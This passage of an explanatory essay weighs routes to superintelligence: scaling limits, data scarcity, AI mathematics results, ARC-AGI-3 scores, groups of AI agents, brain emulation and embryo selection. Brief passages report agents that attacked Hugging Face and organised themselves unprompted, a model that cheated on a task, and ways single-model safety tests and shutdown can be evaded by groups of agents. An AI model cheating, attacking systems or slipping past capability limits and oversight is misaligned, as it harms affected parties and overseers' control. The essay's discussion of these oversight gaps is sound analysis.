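- Planning. Models still struggle to make reliable decisions over many steps when the situation changes in response to what they do.

Researchers are working on all of these. Retrieval systems let a model look up stored information instead of relying on what it has memorised. Designs such as Mamba and S4 handle long texts with less computation. In the usual design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of relating each part to every other part, while in these the work only doubles. Other researchers give AI systems world models, internal simulations in which a system can try out an action before taking it.

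Genewein and colleagues regard these projects as extensions of the current approach. A true paradigm shift might replace text prediction with learning by trial and error from the start, or run AI on chips that imitate the brain's spiking neurons. They consider the timing and effects of such a shift nearly impossible to predict. Forecasters can extrapolate from a decade of spending and efficiency figures, but they have no such data for a method that nobody has invented. Such a method could make AI a thousand times more data-efficient, or it could run into new problems.

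Tom Davidson of Forethought sees the brain as proof that more efficient ways of learning exist, and he expects AI to find them fairly quickly. Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, told Transformer that inventing new paradigms is probably exactly what automated researchers will be bad at. AI researchers have known about the brain's efficiency since the field began, so it doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will work out how to match it.

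A paradigm shift may also be unnecessary. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of DeepMind's scale, combines perfect prediction with planning. Training a large model on text can be seen as roughly approximating the prediction half, so a good enough predictor with planning added might reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find this argument suggestive but not conclusive.

### Running out of human data

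Models are growing faster than the supply of new text to train them on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images and video may last longer, and companies are also turning to synthetic data and training environments, which resemble video games where a model earns points for doing a task well. According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and, by some guesses, use around 20 per cent of their computing power to generate data.

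Some data is hard to get at any price. Reed points out that much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know exists only in their heads. Even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and the delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments, says progress depends on scarce human experts. For instance, training models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system) requires people who are excellent at such attacks, and there aren't many.

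Ding and Wang (2026) argue more precisely, in *Grounded Scaling*, that models can generate as much text as anyone wants, but independent evidence that the text is true is scarce. This would explain why synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but is less useful for running a company. They propose training AI on commercial platforms, where outcomes such as whether a payment clears can be checked. The case for this proposal is weaker than the case for their diagnosis, and both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms.

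If Ding and Wang are right about the shortage, AI will keep improving, but mainly at work that a computer can check. Davidson answers that an AI able to learn many different digital skills quickly has probably found a general way of learning, and would need only a little human data for each new field.

### The cost of further scaling

Further scaling depends on revenue and investors' confidence, and engineering problems make it more expensive. As models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so twice as many chips do less than twice as much useful work.

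Progress in algorithms can partly make up for slower spending, but it may slow down too if researchers don't get more chips for their experiments. Genewein and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic in expecting costs to fall fourfold each year with flat investment.

Even so, higher costs seem more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it. Effective compute increases a millionfold in six years if it grows tenfold a year, in about ten years if it grows fourfold, and in about twenty if it doubles. If superintelligence requires a certain amount of effective compute, slower growth only postpones it. But costs could stop progress altogether if each gain in ability required so much more computing power that it was no longer worth paying for.

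### Can AI go beyond human concepts?

A more fundamental objection is that AI trained on human writing can only rearrange human ideas. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because something that has experiences must connect symbols to the physical world. Today's models learn from text in which people have already made those connections. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

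Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use now, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. The model would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

That is probably true, but no person in Newton's time could have done it either. It took physicists more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics. A fairer test would let the AI run experiments and build on its own discoveries over many rounds. Genewein and colleagues accept that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier, though AI would then have to wait for physical experiments. They also point out that large groups of AI systems might reach superintelligence even if the barrier kept each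 system near human level.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics now offers some evidence on whether AI can go beyond human ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rapid series of results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts notes in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some of the October papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn.

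On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Few people had expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

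According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand yet. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, and two independent groups have confirmed that it is correct. Claude also wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it is more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge did not release it.

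Mathematicians know that the proof works but not yet whether it contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with, whereas the November proof seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

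The abstraction barrier looks less important whether Claude developed new theory or used only existing ideas. If it developed new theory, an AI trained on human concepts has gone beyond them. If it used only existing ideas, those ideas could take mathematicians much further than they realised, and an AI confined to human concepts could still achieve things that people had failed to do for 167 years. This second point would be somewhat weaker if a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, turns out to be correct. Mathematicians are still checking it.

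But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because it needs no physical experiments and software can check the results. Solving a problem is also different from choosing one. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* believes that today's models would not have known how to ask the questions that led to compressed sensing, which lets MRI scanners produce a clear image from far fewer scans. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a test result, but the Riemann proof is weak evidence against it because people chose that problem long ago.

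### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how something unfamiliar behaves. The system plays a turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games don't involve language or specialist knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent as of March.

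ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises trial and error heavily. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system that takes ten times as many actions as the human benchmark gets 1 per cent for that level, not 10 per cent. Custom software helped on games its designers knew but not on others. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

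Scores then rose quickly. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software suited to OpenAI's models, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By mid-November, ARC Prize's results page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent.

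Memory accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two scores. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, this raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent and cut the cost by a third. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had described a similar effect with an earlier model. Part of the apparent lack of intelligence was therefore poor record-keeping, which engineers fixed without a new paradigm. The model's parameters still don't change while it plays, so this isn't full continual learning.

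Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. The result gives some support to Davidson's view that AI can learn general ways of learning, but it covers only the experience Astra needed within each game, after an enormous amount of training. Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost around $19,000, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

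While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in a game and what they did. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded the order in which to move two coloured mechanisms. This is a modest form of concept formation, since nobody had given the model the rules or the notation. But the designers built the games from basic notions that people share, such as objects, so Astra was describing new combinations of familiar things. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

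François Chollet, who helped create the test, said at its release that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, 2026 brought a lot of progress. But we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from more computing power, better methods or AI's help with the research, or how far people would have got without that help.

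Testing the abstraction barrier requires a harder test than mathematics or games. Researchers could give an AI raw measurements from a poorly understood part of nature and see whether it finds a new concept that predicts the result of the next experiment better than existing theories do.

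## Could many AI systems together be superintelligent?

A group of AI systems could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. Human organisations already do things that no individual could. Genewein and colleagues compare a group of AGI systems to a research institution that solves problems too broad for any one scholar. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster as computing improves, would amount to superintelligence. But such a group would have to be well organised. In experiments so far, large groups of AI agents have often done little better than small ones, and sometimes worse.

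### How a group can exceed its members

The simplest advantage of having many AI systems is that they can work in parallel. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of finding a proof, and software can check the result. A hundred independent attempts then have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, though no agent has become any better at mathematics.

A model can work with only so much text at once, but agents can get round this limit by specialising. One might look after a program's database while another deals with its security. Agents can also share a memory, so if one finds that an approach doesn't work, it can leave a note to save the others from trying it. People do this too, but a new colleague may need months to catch up, while a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the others have written down.

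The group also needs some way to allocate work. In a market, agents could bid for tasks, and prices would direct computing power to wherever buyers valued it most. Or one agent could direct all the others. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers and some of it gets lost. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could come close to talking to everyone, so it would need fewer layers. If the workers were copies of one model, they might also share its goals, which human companies can rarely count on.

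### Designed groups and unplanned ones

A fully automated corporation would be a designed group. Genewein and colleagues call such an organisation a group agent if it acts coherently on its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from those of its members.

A superintelligent group could also form without anyone designing it. Genewein and colleagues credit Eric Drexler's 2019 work with the idea that one might emerge from the market for AI services and tools. For example, a company's purchasing agent might hire a translation agent, which pays a third agent to check legal terms, though none of their owners meant to build a larger system. Genewein and colleagues also draw on two 2025 papers by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues about "virtual agent economies", in which agents respond to local incentives such as prices and auctions. The economy as a whole could solve problems in ways that no participant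 understands.

Whoever runs a designed group of AI systems can test it or shut it down, but that would be harder in an agent economy, where there may not even be a list of the members.

Some groups fall between these two types. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents organised themselves into teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had trained some of its models alongside other agents and given them tools for sending messages, so it intended them to be able to cooperate, but it hadn't planned this particular organisation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that developers would start training agents to cooperate instead of prompting them to.

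Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise AI agents, but in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on One Useful Thing, he concludes that he was wrong and that AI can learn this too. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that there is more room for deliberate design, because AI developers have used almost none of a century's research on how team size, hierarchy and conflict affect human groups. If Mollick is right, a loose collection of agents could become an effective organisation before anyone decides that it should.

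### Reinvesting what specialisation saves

Specialisation could also create a feedback loop, the cooperative form of recursive self-improvement. If 1,000 agents find a division of labour that cuts the computing power needed for each job by 20 per cent, the freed computing power can run another 250 agents, and the larger group can divide its work more finely. If every round saves another 20 per cent, the group has more than 9,000 agents after ten rounds. If the percentage saved halves each round, the group never grows beyond about 1,540.

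Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book available.

It isn't clear that AI would benefit from specialisation as much as people do. A person who spends years training as a surgeon can't use those years to train as an engineer, but one general model may already know both subjects. Telling a copy to act as a surgeon saves little if every copy has the same knowledge. The loop would be stronger if small specialised models could replace large general ones for much of the work.

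### Why adding agents stops helping

Some steps of a task can't start until others have finished. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this limits the benefit of working in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

N is the number of agents, and p is the share of the work they can divide among themselves. If p is 90 per cent, adding agents can bring the speed-up close to tenfold but never above it, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes as long as before.

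Agents also spend time reading each other's messages and combining their results. The last column of the table assumes that this adds 36 seconds per agent to a task that would take a single agent 100 hours.

| Agents | Hours needed, with free coordination | Hours needed, with 36 seconds per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 110.0 |

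In this example, a group of about 95 is fastest, and a group of 10,000 is slower than one agent working alone. Real groups can reduce the overhead by splitting into teams, so the exact figures matter less than how quickly a tiny amount per member adds up.

The share of work that agents can divide among themselves may also change. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an Epoch AI report, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to try out improvements over several rounds, and hiring more engineers doesn't remove those rounds. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

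Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred agents estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the error of their average is typically a tenth of one agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 71 per cent of one agent's. Even a million such agents would be no more accurate than two independent ones. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says that AI teams are much less diverse than human ones today, but expects developers to make them more diverse eventually, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

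*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) makes a broader objection to the common argument that AI agents will become collectively intelligent because humans have. It points out that human groups are also capable of collective stupidity. Near-identical agents that read each other's notes seem especially likely to persuade each other of an error.

### What experiments have found

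How much a team of AI agents helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same computing budget, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with averages between 0.170 and 0.346 compared with 0.568.

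One of the Minecraft tasks was to craft a wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The team used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors spread more when nobody checks the members' work. They estimated that mistakes grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by poor coordination rather than the share of tasks failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

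These results come from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's research on groups of agents, has said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Newer models may therefore do better in teams.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested larger groups on tasks that software can score, such as formal proofs and attacks on web browsers. Each agent had 12 hours. Team members had no manager but could post notes on a shared forum. On one machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Ten lone agents use as much computing time as a team of ten, so the team's extra points must have come from sharing notes. Teams of ten also beat the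 best of ten lone agents on seven of the other 11 tasks.

When Wang and colleagues increased a team from 64 agents to 100, its score fell on all four tasks where they tried this. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by between 8 and 30 per cent. Large groups tend to settle on one approach, which hurts the whole group's result if the approach is poor. Separate teams are more likely to try different approaches, and a company can keep the best result.

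Even this way of adding agents has steeply diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a(N)

where μ (mu) is the average score, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, and a(N) depends only on the number of attempts. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for ten thousand. Going from ten attempts to ten thousand therefore adds only 2.4 standard deviations to the best score. A team costs more than a lone agent but raises the average, so a moderate number of small teams works better than either extreme.

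Wang and colleagues also found that putting one agent in charge made their teams worse. This counts against the argument that AI will be good at central direction, although Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator helped with financial analysis. A manager may help most when it is obvious how to divide the work, and least when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

Other experiments suggest that teams are often an expensive way to improve results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers beat a single agent but cost much more, and the gains were largest on easy tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only tied with a single agent on a set of 134 tasks, even with two to three times as much computing power. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent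 Systems* (2026) tested groups of copies of one model. On reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked and then fell sharply as the group grew, and small models did worse in groups of any size than alone.

The evidence conflicts on hard problems. In Wang and colleagues' study, teams helped most where lone agents rarely succeeded. On a difficult task in formal mathematics, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. These agents had 12 hours and a reliable way to check their progress, which may explain why cooperation helped.

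### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has used far larger groups of agents than these experiments did. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents solved a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that, under the standard equations, a smoothly moving fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

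On 1 September, OpenAI's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, the staff asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result.

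They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a better-trained version of the model that had become available. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that software could check.

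The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 48,000 tokens per message. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each sent a message about every 20 minutes. They worked mostly alone and messaged each other occasionally. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

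This run shows that a very large group of agents can work on a hard problem without falling into confusion, but it doesn't show how much the group's size helped. Brown told the Dwarkesh Podcast that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave cooperation less than 10 per cent of the credit and the rest to the underlying model. People also made several decisions that a self-organising group would have to make itself, such as which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups.

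A superintelligence would also have to achieve results like this in other fields. Mathematics is unusually well suited to large groups of agents because they can explore many ideas at once.

### Smarter or only faster?

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of AI agents mostly make AI faster, not more intelligent. This follows his earlier argument that the software loop is five to ten times too weak for an intelligence explosion. Many models of the loop assume that progress speeds up at least in proportion to the number of AI researchers. He cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

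Naam compares several ways the returns to adding agents can diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed amount, such as five points on a test. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. If so, extra copies couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion, because repeated doublings of the workforce would add less and less to the pace of research while ideas kept getting harder to find.

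The experiments partly support him. The gain from picking the best of many attempts grows even more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts. According to Understanding AI, most of the benefit in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 came from going from one agent to 10. A group of 100 agents was well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when they had more time.

One reply is that speed is valuable in itself. Ord estimates that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a λ, the measure of how well researchers work in parallel, of 0.5 to 0.7, which is similar to estimates for human teams. If that held for 10,000 agents, they would finish a task 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent. Faster AI research would bring the next model sooner, and that model may be more intelligent. Brown doubts that large groups will speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but thinks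 a threefold speed-up is possible.

There is also some evidence that teams can do things individuals can't. In September, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley reported that teams outscored single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that one task was finished only by a team. These are only a few examples, but test scores can make large groups look less useful than they are, since a score capped at 100 has to level off even if the group keeps getting better at harder problems.

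Others think the number of agents matters less than how good each one is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Noah Smith, who writes the blog and published Naam's essay there, isn't sure how much the limits of large groups matter while the models are improving so steadily.

Naam is probably right that adding more copies of today's models would not be enough for an explosion. His argument is weaker for groups whose members and organisation also improve. Trammell shows that the result then depends on how quickly better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work together. If that number grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual argument for an explosion is unaffected. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer.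 If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, AI research speeds up once and doesn't keep accelerating. Researchers have barely studied which of these is most likely. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

### The trouble with testing one model at a time

If a group of AI systems became superintelligent, there might be no moment when any single member did. A group's ability depends on how many members it has, how long they work and how they communicate, and its operator can change all of these without training a new model. OpenAI, for example, enlarged its Navier–Stokes effort within days by moving agents from other problems.

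Most tests still measure what a single model can do alone. On the formal mathematics task in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a lone agent averaged 3.5 points, a team of ten averaged 23.2, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. If a safety rule had set a limit of 20 points, a tester who ran one agent would have approved a model that could far exceed it in a group. Teams of a fairly small model also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks when Wang and colleagues spent the same amount on both, so a company might get around a limit on powerful models by running many weaker ones.

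Single-model tests can also make a group look more capable than it is. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models only on tasks they could solve alone when they had all the information. The best model still scored only 82.2 out of 100 as a teammate. When leading models took over a task in which a weaker model had cheated, their success rate fell from 97 to 81 per cent.

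Developers can test their own models in groups of different sizes, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. This gets expensive for groups of thousands, and a result for 100 agents may not hold for 10,000. An agent economy is even harder to test in advance, because its members may belong to different companies and the group doesn't exist until they start dealing with each other. Somebody would have to monitor it while it was running. Genewein and colleagues regard steering such groups as an unsolved problem, along with stopping a few faulty or hostile agents from misleading the rest.

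## Could enhanced or emulated human minds get there?

Three of Bostrom's five routes to superintelligence start from people. Engineers could copy a brain into software, parents could use embryo selection to have more intelligent children, or surgeons could connect brains to computers. Copying a brain has the greatest potential, because an emulated person would have most of the advantages of software. All three look much slower than AI, and embryo selection, which is the furthest along, produces the smallest gains.

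### How to copy a brain

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. It has three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice under a microscope.
2. Interpretation. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses that connect it to other neurons, and estimates how each part behaves.
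3. Simulation. A computer calculates from moment to moment how the neurons affect one another, while a simulated body provides sensations and carries out movements.

Engineers would not have to understand how the brain thinks to emulate it. They would need a list of its parts, their connections and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Similarly, hobbyists run old console games on modern computers by imitating the console's chips, and they don't need to know how each game works.

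Brain emulation assumes that a simulation can leave out details below some level. A program that imitates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in its circuits, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Turbulent water can't be simplified in this way, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect.

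Most experts at a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held in 2007 expected that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lies somewhere between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of a cell. Running a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second with simple spiking neurons, about 10^22 with a model of the voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron, and about 10^25 with the chemistry included. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the intermediate level is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. They based this date mainly on trends in computing power, but collecting the necessary brain data may take longer.

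### From worms to people

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then. It put more weight on recording living brains, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or quickly each neuron responds.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Simulated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About 50% of neurons | Basic behaviours, with a simulated body |
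| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | All imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About 1 million neurons | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
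| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | Tiny areas, in patients | Networks near human scale, with simplified neurons |

The human entry for wiring overstates the progress, because people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that cubic millimetre. The simulations near human scale test whether computers can handle a network of that size, and they don't reproduce anybody's brain.

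The worm C. elegans is the best reason for caution about brain emulation. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later their models reproduce only some of its behaviour. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little about the molecules that determine its strength. Scientists could infer that strength from recordings of the living brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that knowledge to interpret scans of larger brains. Nobody knows yet whether this will work for a human brain.

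Scale is the other problem. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in five years would take about 60,000 microscopes. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

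These obstacles are mostly cost and engineering problems, and few people are working on them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human brain emulation is likely a few decades away.

### Why choosing among embryos soon stops helping

In embryo selection, a fertility clinic fertilises several eggs, reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo and implants the one with the best polygenic score. This score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ.

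Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, explains. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is then

gain = σ · a(N)

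where σ is that standard deviation and a(N) is the same slowly rising factor that describes the best of N attempts by AI agents.

| Embryos | a(N) | Gain if σ is 7.5 | Gain if σ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24 points | 13 points |

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to be the best so far. The eleventh has a one in eleven chance, but the thousandth has only a one in a thousand chance, and its margin over the previous best would probably be smaller.

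The last column is closer to what current genetics supports. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 11.5 points depends on a score that captures nearly all the relevant genetic differences, which did not exist. According to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, genetic data could predict only about 2 per cent of the variation in education and IQ around the time of their paper.

Scores have improved since, but part of their predictive power doesn't help parents choose between embryos. Some variants predict IQ because they are more common in families that also provide more schooling or money, and all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same family. To exclude this effect, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a within-family estimate, in which the genes account for 14 per cent of the variation in IQ. Half of that genetic variation lies between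 siblings, so siblings' scores have a standard deviation of about 15 · √0.07, or 4 points. So the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points at most. *How to Make Superbabies*, a far more enthusiastic essay, also gives about 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for two hundred.

Six IQ points would lift an average person to about the 66th percentile. Real clinics would achieve less, because a patient often has only about five embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or implantation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that the genetic scores available in 2016 could add about 3 points with ten embryos in theory, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points after such losses. Today's scores would do better, but embryo selection would not produce superintelligence by itself. Shulman and Bostrom also expected its effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

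### Many generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection could go much further. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. Each round shuffles the genes again, so repeated selection can gain more than choosing once from a large batch. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add about 30 points if each round gained 6, while choosing one from all 50 embryos at once would add only about 9.

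The real total would probably be lower, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on. Breeding from a few related embryos also brings harmful recessive genes together, so the laboratory would need many donors or use some of its selection to avoid those genes. The resulting children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which many parents would dislike. Researchers build polygenic scores from ordinary people's data, and nobody knows whether the scores would still work for combinations of genes that no person has had.

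The main technical obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth from such cells, which would establish only one step of the process. Public opposition is another obstacle. In surveys, between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that approval of in vitro fertilisation was also low until the first healthy baby was born in 1978.

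If all this worked, the children might be several standard deviations above average, and a society with many such people could be far better at science than ours. But each of them would still think at the speed of a human brain and need to sleep. DeepMind's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts, which a single enhanced person almost certainly could not do, though a large community of them might eventually.

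### Do implants add anything?

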